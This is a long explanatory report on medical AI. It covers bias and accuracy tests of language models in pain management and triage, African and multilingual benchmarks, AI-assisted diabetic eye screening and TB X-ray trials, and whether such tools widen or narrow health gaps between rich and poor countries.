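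In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) got a far more reassuring result. Doctors have a poor record on such bias. In one emergency study the paper cites, 45% of women and 56% of men with similar pain scores received an opioid. Young and Matthews gave 17 models 56 pain cases and varied the patient's race and sex. Some versions stated these outright, while others only implied them through a name, in case explicit labels made the models less likely to show bias.

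None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Every difference in pain rating was small, at most 0.17 points out of 10 on the larger set of cases. When they corrected within each model separately, six differences remained significant, and in all six the model rated a Black patient's pain higher or offered an opioid more often.

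The opioid results are less conclusive. For 170 of 238 comparisons on the larger set, the data rule out a gap of more than 5 percentage points in how often the model offered an opioid. A larger gap remains possible for the other 68, up to 16 points in the least certain case, which is bigger than the 11-point gap between men and women in the emergency study.

The choice of model mattered much more than the patient's identity. Depending on the model and its settings, the same White male patients got the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers.

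Patients also differ in how they write. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on patients' messages altered in ways that should not affect treatment, such as adding typing errors or informal language. The models became less accurate in ways that led them to recommend less care, and the effects differed between men and women.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, compared models with physicians at judging whether patients could look after themselves, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. On the original messages, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority view 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for individual physicians. When the messages were made more emotional or colloquial, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped by 10 points.

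A rewrite can accidentally change the medical facts, so the researchers also analyzed only the cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. On these cases, averaged over all the changes to tone and gender, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o and by 13 or more for two other models, while physicians' accuracy barely changed. The models in this study tended to recommend too much care, and the rewrites made this worse, whereas the 2025 study found that altered messages led to less care. Informal writers may therefore get worse advice, but nobody can predict whether it will be too cautious or not cautious enough.

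| What changed | Models | Effect on advice |
|---|---|---|
| Race, sexuality, income or housing | Nine, published 2025 | Several labels changed tests, urgency and mental health referrals |
| Race and gender | ChatGPT Health, January 2026 | None detected in 960 triage answers |
| Race and sex, stated or implied by a name | 17, published November 2026 | Almost none on pain ratings, less certain on opioids |
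| Tone and gender | Five, published September 2026 | Models changed their advice more than physicians did |

### Why the tests disagree

The tests changed different details about the patient. The two that found little effect of the patient's identity changed only race and sex or gender, which developers have probably worked hardest on. Young and Matthews cite a triage study in which models wrongly changed a patient's priority because of psychiatric history, homelessness or substance use, but not because of race, language or insurance. A model could therefore pass a test on race and still treat homeless patients differently.

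The tasks also differed. A patient's race may influence whether a model suggests a mental health assessment without affecting how it rates the pain of a broken leg. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, Qwen suggested that women needed less pain medication. Young and Matthews tested other versions of Qwen on different cases and found no consistent sex difference in pain ratings.

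Small details of a test can hide bias. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain score in the case. Two of the four models repeated that score every time, which would have hidden any bias, so Young and Matthews removed it before the main experiment.

Other tests can mistake randomness for bias if they don't measure how much a model's answers vary when the same question is repeated. When Young and Matthews asked the model Ministral 3 the same question twice, its pain rating changed in 35% of pairs. When they changed the patient's identity but kept the number that controls the model's random choices the same, the rating changed in only 5% of pairs.

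The Mount Sinai triage test had 480 answers each for men and women, so it could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points. Model age probably also explains some of the disagreement between studies, since older models such as GPT-3 showed differences by race and gender on the same pain cases that Young and Matthews used.

### Other languages and other diseases

A model trained mostly on English text from rich countries may perform poorly elsewhere, both in understanding the language and in judging the likely diagnosis. A child's fever in Ohio is usually caused by a passing virus, but in much of Nigeria malaria is a leading possibility. Advice can also be correct but impossible to follow. A Nigerian doctor complained that one model recommended ultrasound scans more often than a rural clinic could provide them.

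*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (Ali, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well software could sort notes about bone and joint problems in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six categories. General-purpose language models did substantially worse than smaller programs trained for the task, and their performance varied by language. On 5,000 notes, accepting every answer would have let through about 1,425 errors. Rules that passed doubtful notes to a person reduced this to about 560, but the person had to review about 1,385 notes. This is worthwhile if somebody is available to read them. If the rules flag more notes in one language, though, patients who speak it will wait longer.

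AfriMed-QA tests medical knowledge with about 15,000 questions from more than 60 medical schools in 16 African countries. Models scored lower on its multiple-choice questions than on US licensing questions, and general-purpose models did better than those built for medicine. The small models that could run offline on a phone struggled to reach a pass mark.

*IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested a model's triage of fever in Nigeria with 200 artificial cases that matched the statistics of 1,200 real visits to health centers in Oyo State. The model had to choose between immediate referral, same-day referral and treatment at the center.

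| Model | Correct triage |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.0% |

Half of the cases needed immediate referral, so a program that always answered "refer now" would have scored 50%, more than two of these models did. It would also have earned a perfect safety score, which dropped only when a model kept an emergency at the health center. All six models tested scored 100% on safety, including two whose answers the software could almost never read, so the perfect scores are weak evidence of safety.

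Gabriel and colleagues gave every model the same prompt, so their experiment can't support their conclusion that systems with built-in World Health Organization guidelines do better than general-purpose models. The lead researcher also founded a product that runs on Claude Sonnet, and set the correct answers without a panel of physicians. No health workers took the test, so the study doesn't show whether the 67.5% result is better or worse than current practice.

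Extra training on local material has had mixed results. Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026), at the Nigerian organization HelpMum, trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on questions about either pregnancy or vaccination. Two Nigerian physicians rated the answers to 100 questions on each subject without knowing which model had written them.

| Subject | Original model, out of 5 | Retrained model, out of 5 | Serious problems flagged |
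|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy and newborns | 4.07 | 4.27 | 14 before, 7 after |
| Vaccination | 4.25 | 4.03 | 13 before, 38 after |

Many of the vaccination model's new errors concerned keeping vaccines cold, including during power cuts. Clinicians had written or checked about a third of the pregnancy material, while GPT-4o had generated 89% of the vaccination material from web pages. This could explain the difference, but the pregnancy model also had four times as many training examples. Both physicians worked for HelpMum, but that bias would have favored the retrained models, so it can't explain the poor vaccination result. The study did not include answers from clinicians.

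Two African studies compared AI models with local clinicians. In Rwanda, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) collected more than 5,600 questions from 101 community health workers and had experts rate a sample of answers from five models and from local clinicians. Every model scored higher than the clinicians on all 11 measures, and the models did only slightly worse in Kinyarwanda than in English. A 2025 study in Kenya used 507 cases written by nurses. Physicians rated how well the answers followed guidelines, giving local clinicians about 2.9 out of 5 and the five models between 4.3 and 4.7. The clinicians did about as well as the models at leaving out irrelevant material and avoiding social bias.

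These are large gaps, but both studies rated written answers, and the Kano study showed that better-rated text does not necessarily mean better care. Models also write long, tidy answers in seconds, while a busy clinician may know more than the two lines they typed. The Rwandan and Kenyan results are good evidence that models have enough knowledge to be useful to health workers there, but much weaker evidence that they would treat patients better.

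## Has AI brought care to people who lacked it?

AI has brought tests to people who were not getting them, and in randomized trials in Rwanda and Tanzania it also helped more of the people who needed a specialist to reach one. The best evidence is for diabetic eye screening, followed by reading chest X-rays for tuberculosis. The gains shrink at each step after testing. In the Tanzanian trial, almost two-thirds of the people who needed an eye clinic did not reach one within eight weeks, even with AI, and few studies have followed patients as far as treatment.

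### An eye exam without a second appointment

People with diabetes need regular eye exams, which often means a separate trip to an eye specialist. ACCESS, a US trial at one children's diabetes center, tested whether software could do the exam on the spot. The researchers randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 either to an exam read by IDx-DR, a program the FDA authorized in 2018, or to a referral to an eye-care provider. Ansari, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, report that everyone in the AI group completed an exam, compared with 22% of those referred. This is partly because the AI group was already at the center where the camera was, which is a good reason to put cameras in diabetes centers.

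The software flagged 25 of the 81 people in the AI group, and 16 of them (64%) went on to a specialist. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the same 22%, or 18 of 83 people, in the other group. The comparison favors the software because those 83 had only been told to book a routine exam, and people who have just heard that something looks wrong have a much stronger reason to go.

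Specialists saw 16 flagged people from the AI group and 18 people from the other group, so their workload was nearly the same. If eye disease was equally common in both groups and didn't affect who kept the appointment, the software would have flagged only five or six of those 18. On those assumptions, specialists saw about three times as many people with suspicious results in the AI group for about the same amount of work.

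### Getting the result on the spot

In Rwanda and Tanzania, the main obstacle was the wait for results. Clinics took patients' photographs, someone elsewhere graded them, and the results came days or weeks later.

The Rwandan trial, RAIDERS, ran at four facilities from March to July 2021. Software flagged 275 of 823 people with diabetes, and the researchers randomly assigned those 275 to hear the result immediately or to get referral advice 3 to 5 days later, after a human had graded the photographs. Within 30 days of being told, 51.5% (70 of 136) of the immediate group and 39.6% (55 of 139) of the delayed group had gone to the specialist. Because the software had flagged everyone in both groups, this is a fairly good test of the effect of speed. The difference was only just statistically significant, and would not have been if one fewer person in the immediate group had gone. Men had about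 twice the odds of attending that women had.

The Tanzanian trial is larger and more convincing. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) and the Kilimanjaro Christian Medical Centre ran it at 24 hospitals with 2,378 people, and LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) announced the results in October. Among people whose eye disease needed a specialist, 35.9% of the AI group attended within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the standard group. Those who attended took an average of 10.9 days to do so with AI and 36.9 days without, according to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*.

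*Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues, 2024) describes the two procedures. In the standard one, staff took the photographs back to the referral hospital on a laptop, a trainee eye doctor graded them, and patients got their results by phone, typically two to four weeks later. In the AI one, the software graded the photographs immediately, and a member of the screening team then told the patient the result, explained that the disease can cause blindness and that safe treatments exist, and described how to get to the clinic. Staff used the same script when they phoned patients in the standard group.

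The trial therefore tested fast grading and a face-to-face conversation together. A trained person in the clinic could have provided both without AI, but Tanzania has too few such people, so the software made the conversation possible. A phone call would be a poor substitute for that conversation because many older and poorer patients in the region have little or no access to a phone.

The eight-week limit probably favors AI somewhat, because a patient who got the call in week four had only four weeks left to attend. Some people in the standard group may have gone later. Cleland and colleagues chose eight weeks partly because a shorter limit would have been less fair.

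An earlier screening program in the same region, without AI, reported that 42% of the people it referred attended. That figure isn't directly comparable with the trial's 35.9%, because the trial counted everyone whose photographs showed referable disease or were unreadable according to expert British graders, including anyone the screening had missed.

The referral hospital offers laser treatment and eye injections, so the extra visits probably saved some people's sight. The trial was too small to confirm this or to show whether more people started treatment. Tanzania's health ministry, a partner in the research, has committed to adding AI to screening in several regions.

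### Is it the software or the new route to the clinic?

Leigh and colleagues pooled six studies published before the Tanzanian results. People in AI-assisted programs were 1.89 times as likely to attend a specialist appointment as people in usual programs (confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03).

| Study | Attended with AI | Attended without AI | What the comparison group received |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, ACCESS | 64% | 22% | Routine referral for everyone |
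| US, primary care clinic | 55.4% | 18.7% | Routine referral for everyone, in an earlier period |
| US, remote grading | 35.5% | 12.0% | Human grading, in an earlier period |
| China | 77.8% | 58.4% | Human grading, in the previous six weeks |
| Rwanda | 51.5% | 39.6% | Advice 3 to 5 days later |
| Thailand | 89.1% | 70.9% or 77.3% (the review gives both) | Human grading, in alternate weeks |

Results varied so much between studies that the average is a poor prediction for any particular clinic. Leigh and colleagues estimate that about 92% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. They rate the certainty of the evidence as low, and only ACCESS and the Rwandan trial were randomized.

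The two largest gains, 42 and 37 percentage points, came from clinics that had been referring everyone with diabetes and switched to referring only people whom the software flagged. Where human graders were already sorting patients, the gains were about 12 to 24 points. Some programs also phoned patients to arrange the appointment, sent reminders or gave extra education. Leigh and colleagues conclude, probably correctly, that redesigning the whole process produced much of the benefit. But the two largest gains also have the problem described above for ACCESS, since they come from comparing people who had a worrying result with people who had no result.

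About one more patient completes a referral for every four referred. The review gives this as one for every four screened, but its percentages leave out everyone the software cleared. In Rwanda, the software flagged a third of the people screened, and attendance among those flagged rose by 12 percentage points, or one extra visit for every 25 people screened.

Simple reminders can achieve as much without AI. The review *Eye care interventions that reduce access inequities* describes a randomized trial in rural China in which two text messages in the week of the appointment raised attendance from 14.0% to 42.9%. That 29-point gain was larger than the gains in Rwanda or Tanzania, though the settings differ too much to rank the two methods. A program that can't afford the software could start with text messages, at least where patients have phones.

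The Chinese study in the table combined both kinds of AI in one system, DeepDR-LLM, which joined retinal software to a language model that drafted treatment advice for primary care doctors from the patient's history and tests. Zhang and colleagues report that doctors identified disease that needed referral more accurately with the system (92.3% against 81.0% without it) and that patients managed their diabetes better. The study used a single center, and the doctors worked first without the system and then with it, so other changes over the 12 weeks could explain some of the improvement.

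### When the photograph fails

Software can't grade a photograph that is too dark or blurred. In the Thai study, which used Google's retinal program ARDA, 58.3% of the images were ungradable. Staff did not dilate patients' pupils from January to March but began to in April. Ungradable images were also common in the United States, at 29.4% in the primary care clinic and 35.0% in the remote-grading study.

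The Thai program referred patients to a specialist if their photographs were unreadable. This is the safe choice, but it uses up time that the software was supposed to save. It also makes the 89.1% attendance rate less impressive, because some of those visits were by people with healthy eyes. The Rwandan and Chinese studies left out patients with unreadable photographs, so their results don't show what happens to them.

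The Tanzanian team planned for these problems. Everyone got eye drops and waited 30 minutes before the photograph. The team also wanted software that had regulatory approval, worked without an internet connection, had evidence from an African population and could handle different cameras. Only one product on the market, SELENA+, met all four conditions.

Software cannot make up for a shortage of specialists. Zhang and colleagues cite estimates of 3.7 ophthalmologists per million people in low-income countries and 76.2 per million in high-income ones. In the earlier Kilimanjaro program, the same few staff often screened patients, followed them up and treated them. AI relieves such staff of grading but refers more patients to them, so a clinic that is already full may only end up with a longer queue.

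### Why software may replace the X-ray reader

Tuberculosis (TB) is curable but killed over 1.23 million people in 2024 (Carnimeo, *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*). A chest X-ray often shows the disease before the patient feels ill, but many places where TB is common have few people who can read one. Software gives an immediate score from the X-ray for how likely TB is (Min, Halton and colleagues, 2025, *Scanned*).

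Since 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) has accepted software in place of a human reader when screening people aged 15 and over for tuberculosis (TB). It based the decision on the accuracy of three products, and in June 2025 it approved six, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rates the certainty of the evidence as low. Products must meet minimum performance requirements to be approved, and WHO says in *Screening and Triage of TB using Computer Aided Detection Software* that it will remove those that fail to comply.

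Replacing a doctor with software on low-certainty evidence is easier to justify for these X-rays than for breast scans. Breast screening programs have far better evidence but have mostly kept at least one radiologist on every scan. For these X-rays, the software doesn't make the diagnosis, and anyone it flags gives a sputum sample for a laboratory test, which corrects most false alarms. In many places, the realistic alternative is also that nobody reads the X-ray. The weak point is missed cases, because people the software clears usually get no further test.

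### Choosing the cut-off in Manila

Each program has to decide what score is high enough to justify a sputum test. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes how the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières did this in Tondo, a poor and crowded district of Manila. The team first set the cut-off at 25 out of 100, because that would refer about 35% of people, the same share its radiologists had been referring. After two weeks the software was referring 37.5%, so the team raised the cut-off to 28. Eight months later the team raised it to 32.

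For every 1,000 people screened, the last two settings gave roughly these results:

| | Cut-off 28 | Cut-off 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Referred for a sputum test | 326 | Fewer than 250 |
| Confirmed TB | 49 | 42 |
| Confirmed cases among those referred | 15% | At least 17% |

The higher cut-off avoided at least 76 referrals per 1,000 people but found 7 fewer cases. Finding each of those 7 would have taken about 11 more referrals. That seems worthwhile for a deadly infectious disease, unless the laboratory can't handle the samples or the queue drives people away. The team changed the cut-off for practical reasons like these, after consulting the staff.

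The comparison is only approximate, because the team screened different people in the two periods, and TB may have been less common in the later group. The team also tested only people above the cut-off, so nobody knows how many cases the software missed at either setting. Testing a random sample of the people the software cleared would give an estimate.

Over about a year the campaign screened 14,739 people and found 633 cases of TB. Staff told Carnimeo and colleagues in interviews that the software let them screen more people. Local people had mixed views about how far to trust it.

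Adding a cheap blood test for inflammation to the X-ray software brought no benefit in tuberculosis screening, according to IDSA Reporter's *Adding CRP to CAD-guided TB screening offers no benefit* (2026).

### After the X-ray

A much larger program in Delhi's slums shows how many people drop out between the X-ray and the diagnosis. Between July 2025 and March 2026, health workers X-rayed 168,568 people at temporary camps in schools, community halls and similar places, using software from the Indian company Qure.ai. The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026) gives the figures:

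| Step | People | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|
| X-rayed | 168,568 | – |
| Flagged by the software | 18,377 | 10.9% |
| Completed the laboratory test | 16,866 | 91.7% |
| Confirmed TB | 877 | 5.2% |

Of the people flagged, 91.7% completed the laboratory test, a far higher follow-up rate than any of the African eye programs achieved. One likely reason is that staff offered to collect the sputum and send it to the laboratory, so patients did not have to find a specialist. The other 1,511 flagged people did not complete the test. If TB was as common among them as among those who did, about 79 cases went undetected.

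The program probably reached many people whom ordinary services would have missed. In India's national TB survey, more than 40% of people with confirmed disease did not report the symptoms that health workers normally ask about. If that held in Delhi, asking about symptoms would have missed about 350 of the 877. But the program had no comparison group, and some of these people would have become ill enough to be diagnosed later anyway. The program X-rayed only about one in eleven of the area's 1.83 million residents, although children under 15 were not eligible.

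These totals count diagnoses, but TB patients benefit only if they then take months of medicine. Measuring the effect on deaths takes a study such as the randomized trial in *Enhanced tuberculosis screening using computer‐aided X‐ray diagnosis* (Burke, Nyirenda and colleagues, 2022), which was designed to test whether better screening reduces deaths among hospital patients with HIV in Malawi, for whom TB is a major killer. The screening combined the X-ray software with a sensitive urine test, so the trial cannot measure the software's effect separately. Screening programs could also report, at little cost, how many of the people they diagnose start treatment and how many finish it.

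## Would AI widen or narrow the gap between rich and poor countries?

AI could widen or narrow the gap, and nobody has yet compared countries in a way that would settle the question. People in poor countries could gain more from good advice, because many of them have no doctor to ask. But fewer of them can get that advice or the recommended treatment.

Julian Tudor Hart, a family doctor in a Welsh mining village, wrote in *The Lancet* in 1971 that good medical care tends to be scarcest where people need it most. He called this the "inverse care law" and added that the tendency is stronger where medicine is more exposed to market forces. The second point matters more here because private companies make nearly all the leading AI models. If the law holds for AI, the best tools will go first to people who already have good doctors.

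### The starting gap

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, according to Agweyu and colleagues. That is a thirteenfold difference, and the gap between some individual countries is wider. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Could AI widen global health inequalities?* gives about 33 doctors per 10,000 people for the UK and 1.3 for Tanzania, a ratio of 25 to 1.

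Counting only doctors exaggerates the gap in care, since clinical officers do much of a doctor's work in Kenya and elsewhere. But other health workers are scarce too. Rwanda has one health worker for every 1,000 patients, while the recommended number is four (Africanews' *Rwanda to test AI-powered technology in clinics* (2026)).

Agweyu and colleagues also cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. This is probably the best argument for giving health workers better advice, because it means that getting people to a clinic isn't enough. Better advice wouldn't prevent all of those deaths, since a clinical officer can diagnose pneumonia correctly and have no oxygen to give. The other 40% of deaths are among people who never reached care, and a tool on a clinic's computer wouldn't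 help them.

### The case for narrowing

Bill Gates is the best-known advocate of the view that AI could narrow the gap. In *Expanding access to health care through AI*, his launch post for a clinic program in Africa, Gates (2026) argued that people in poorer places shouldn't have to wait decades for new technology. Rwanda's health minister, Sabin Nsanzimana, goes further and calls AI the third great discovery in medicine, after vaccines and antibiotics, according to The New Times' *Rwanda to benefit from Bill Gates $50m AI healthcare initiative*. That is a strong claim, since no randomized trial has yet shown that AI makes clinic patients measurably healthier. Gates has acknowledged a "potential bias" because he still has financial ties to the technology industry (AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (2026)).

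AI can improve care more where care is worse to begin with. That probably helps explain why it raised Pakistani physicians' scores on written cases far more than it raised American physicians' scores.

Low cost is the other attraction. The language model in the Kenyan trial cost 4 cents per patient. At that price, using it for every clinic visit in a country of 50 million people who average two visits a year would cost about $4 million annually, or 8 cents per person. Computers, electronic records, electricity and training would cost far more, but a country needs most of these anyway.

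### Tools that work without the internet

Penda's tool sends each patient's notes to a remote server, so a clinic without an internet connection can't use it. One solution is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machine.

Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, built such a system at Soroti University in Uganda, which has about 0.17 physicians per 1,000 people. They took a small open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, and trained it further on cases that reflect East African diseases, which took under two hours on one powerful chip. The finished file is 1.93 gigabytes, and if the connection drops during the download, it resumes where it stopped. Once downloaded, the model runs offline on an ordinary laptop.

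It is impressive that a small team can do this, but there is much less evidence that the system diagnoses well. Its first choice was right in 8 of 10 test cases, with a confidence interval of 49% to 94%, and those cases came from the same templates as the training data. Each stage, such as listing diagnoses or recommending tests, takes 40 to 60 seconds. A clinical officer in Soroti may see 80 to 120 patients a day, which leaves four to six minutes each. Running four stages would take about three or four of those minutes, so an officer might use the system only for puzzling cases.

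Small models also tend to contain less knowledge. In the Nigerian fever test, a model with 8 billion parameters did far worse than the best large one, and Aletheia's model has only 3 billion. So a clinic without internet can use AI, but its AI will probably be worse than a connected clinic's.

A doctor who has worked at a Lagos hospital takes a stronger position in *Offline-First AI Is the Only Kind That Makes Sense for Nigerian Healthcare* (2026). "Only" seems too strong, at least for Africa as a whole, because Penda's connected tool ran in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Plain text messages can also reach people who have no smartphone. Jacaranda Health's PROMPTS service, which texts health advice and uses AI to help answer questions, had reached 4.4 million mothers in four African countries by November 20, 2026, according to *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers*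 (Williams, 2026). That count is Jacaranda's own and doesn't measure how many mothers the service helped. Jacaranda says that randomized trials have tested the service's effect. It also tracks routine measures such as the share of messages that arrive and the share of questions that staff resolve, and this monitoring caught problems in Ghana.

### The case for widening

Gates also expects this outcome if nobody intervenes. He said in Rwanda in July that AI, left to its normal course, "will be in the rich countries" because of the profit motive and what customers can pay (allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026)). This is close to the second half of Tudor Hart's law. Optimists and pessimists therefore disagree mostly about whether governments and donors will do enough to prevent this.

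The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, estimated in late 2025 that 94% of people in high-income countries used the internet, compared with 23% in low-income countries. HLTH (2026) reports that about 97% of Rwandans have internet access, but this almost certainly means that they live within range of a signal. Even where African countries have networks, many people have no smartphone or can't afford the data.

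A 2023 report by the World Health Organization, the World Bank and two energy agencies found that more than one in ten health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia had no electricity, and that half of the facilities in sub-Saharan Africa had no reliable supply. In *Innovating for Health Equity*, the global health scholar Ilona Kickbusch writes that billions of people live far from trained clinicians, dependable supply chains or even stable electricity.

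Recent aid cuts have made this worse by closing thousands of clinics, according to Rinaldi's *Bill Gates scommette un miliardo di dollari sull'IA* (2026). Even correct AI advice to take a baby to a clinic does little good if the clinic has closed.

Chatbot subscriptions have typically cost about $20 a month, or $240 a year. That is at least a fifth of average income in countries the World Bank classes as low-income, where the average is roughly $1,100 a person or less. OpenAI has sold a cheaper plan in India since 2025, and free versions are widely available, but free users generally get weaker models or tighter limits. OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for clinicians is free to verified medical professionals in the United States (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results*, 2026), who are among the people least in need of free access.

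More than 90% of the data that trained early language models came from English-language sources, according to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026). Newer models handle other languages better, and in the Rwandan test they did only slightly worse in Kinyarwanda than in English. Missing health records are harder to fix. Mary-Ann Etiebet, who runs the health organization Vital Strategies, says that billions of people live in "data deserts" without the basic digital systems that AI needs to spread (Vital Strategies, *Global scan shows AI's promise for health*, 2026). The International Centre for Eye Health also reports a substantial mismatch between the places that study AI for eye care and the places that most need new ways to provide it.

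Ricardo Baptista Leite, head of the international agency HealthAI, argues in Devex's *No health reform without better AI governance* that countries differ in their ability to regulate as well as in their access to technology. In the London mammogram test, Google's software flagged far too many women, and researchers noticed within about two weeks because they had good records and human readers to compare it with. A country with neither could run a badly calibrated program for years without finding out.

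Most of these tools run on models controlled by a few American and Chinese companies, so a health ministry can do little if a company raises its price or retires a model that clinics rely on. Open-weight models reduce this risk because nobody can take back a file that is already on a laptop, but their licenses can still restrict use. Walusimbi and colleagues describe the license of their base model as permissive, but Alibaba released that size for research and other non-commercial use, which could become a problem if a company wanted to sell the tool to hospitals.

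Dependence on donors is just as awkward. Foreign aid has fallen by more than 25%, and debt is squeezing poor countries' budgets (IT-Online, 2026). Undark (2025) reports criticism that the Gates Foundation is less accountable than other global health donors. The foundation promotes medical AI and pays for much of the research on whether it works, including the Kenyan trial. That trial's disappointing main result still came out, which is reassuring in this case, but Kenyan voters can't remove a foundation whose priorities they dislike.

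### Doctors for the rich, software for the poor

Even if AI helps poor people, it might leave them relying on software while the rich see doctors. Nellie Bowles's *Human Contact Is Now a Luxury Good* (*The New York Times*, 2019) made the general version of this argument. According to GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026), a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* raises a related worry, treating people's growing reliance on chatbots as a sign that health care is failing to reach them. In the United States, KFF's poll gives this some support, as poorer chatbot users were more likely to say they had asked a chatbot because they couldn't afford to see someone.

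The usual reply is that medical AI should be compared with the care people would otherwise get, which may be none for a woman who lives a day's walk from the nearest clinic. Withholding a decent chatbot from her because she deserves a doctor would leave her with neither. Rwanda's health ministry also says it wants the technology to strengthen clinical judgment, not replace it.

This reply is convincing about the individual patient, but it takes the shortage of doctors as fixed. A finance minister who can point to an app may find it easier to leave nursing posts empty, and in ten years the app would be the only option for people who might otherwise have had a nurse. Nobody has evidence either way, but it would be fairly easy to check by tracking whether countries that adopt medical AI keep training and hiring clinicians at the same rate.

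The safeguards that rich countries favor also put poor countries at a disadvantage. The safest way to use a diagnostic chatbot is for a doctor to watch every conversation, as in the Boston study. Suppose each person has one 20-minute chat a year and each doctor works 1,800 hours a year. Supervision would then take about 333 hours per 1,000 people. That is about 5% of doctors' working time where there are 3.9 doctors per 1,000 people, but over 60% where there are 0.3. A doctor would therefore supervise the chatbot in Boston but probably not in rural Uganda, where patients are likely to be sicker when they ask for advice.

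Not every use of AI has this effect. In Tanzania, the retinal software roughly doubled the share of patients with serious eye disease who reached a specialist. The two-tier objection applies much better to software that patients use instead of seeing a clinician than to software that refers them to one.

### An illustrative calculation

It helps to break the question into three parts that people often blur together:

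benefit = people reached × improvement over present care × chance that treatment follows

The numbers below are invented to show how the parts interact and don't estimate the effect in any real country. Each column starts with 1,000 people who have a treatable illness.

| | Rich country | Poor country | Poor country, lower reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people the tool reaches | 90% | 25% | 15% |
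| Extra correct diagnoses per 100 people reached | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Chance that treatment follows | 95% | 40% | 40% |
| Extra people treated, per 1,000 ill | 17 | 20 | 12 |

In the first two columns, the poor country gains more even though the tool reaches about a quarter as many of its people, because each person reached benefits much more. The rich country gains more if, in the poor country, the tool reaches 15% of people instead of 25%, the chance of treatment drops below about 34%, or the tool adds fewer than about 17 correct diagnoses per 100.

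Some real figures are close to these thresholds. About 23% of people in low-income countries use the internet, and with AI's help, 36% of the Tanzanian patients who needed an eye specialist reached one within eight weeks. With those figures in place of 25% and 40%, the poor country's gain is 16.6 people per 1,000, slightly less than the rich country's.

The improvement of 20 per 100 is the least certain figure. It is somewhat below the 27.5-point gain in the Pakistani trial, but physicians who examined the patients in Kano saw little or no improvement. If the true figure were 5 per 100, the poor country would gain 5 people per 1,000, and the rich country would gain much more.

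Delay also matters. If the rich country adopts the tool now and gains 17 people per 1,000 every year, it will have gained about 171 after ten years. The poor country, gaining 20 a year, would have gained less by then if it started two years later. This is the strongest form of Gates's case for an early start in Africa, though it assumes the early version of the tool works.

The answer can depend on how one measures the gap. Suppose 800 of 1,000 ill people in the rich country get the right treatment today, compared with 200 of 1,000 in the poor country. If AI adds 17 and 12 to these numbers, the absolute gap widens from 600 to 605 people, but the relative gap narrows from a ratio of 4.0 to about 3.9.

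The formula leaves out harm. Wrong advice does more damage where no doctor will catch it, so a version that included harm would subtract more for the poor country.

### What the programs have delivered

The best-known program is Horizon1000, which the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced in January 2026. They plan to spend $50 million to put AI tools into 1,000 primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028, according to allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026). That is $50,000 per clinic, enough to run a language model for 1.25 million visits at 4 cents a patient. As is typical, nearly all of the money must therefore be going to other things, such as equipment, connections and training.

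Rwanda planned to start with more than 50 clinics, about 5% of the target, and HLTH lists Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria as the next countries. In September, AsiaOne still described a Rwandan pilot that would "soon" include other countries. Because the headline target is a number of clinics, the partners could meet it without making anyone healthier. *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*, a post by NPW on an online health information forum, suggested starting from what health workers need to know and testing each part of the program separately. That would be slower but would show which parts are worth copying.

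Most of the other money is too new to have achieved much:

| Program | Commitment | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon1000 | $50 million, 1,000 clinics by 2028 | Pilot in Rwanda as of September |
| Gates Foundation AI pledge | At least $1 billion over two years, about $400 million of it for health | Announced in September |
| Amazon Web Services health initiative | $100 million in cloud and AI credits | Reported in November, with Kenyan providers among the participants |
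| Rwanda AI Scaling Hub | Up to $7.5 million over three years | Agreement in place, covers more than health |
| PROMPTS text messages | Ongoing service | 4.4 million mothers reached in four countries |

*AWS Commits $100m in Cloud and AI Credits to Health Projects* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a donation made in credits. Credits cost the donor less than cash because the company provides its own services. They also encourage a clinic to build on that company's systems, which the clinic must pay for when the credits run out.

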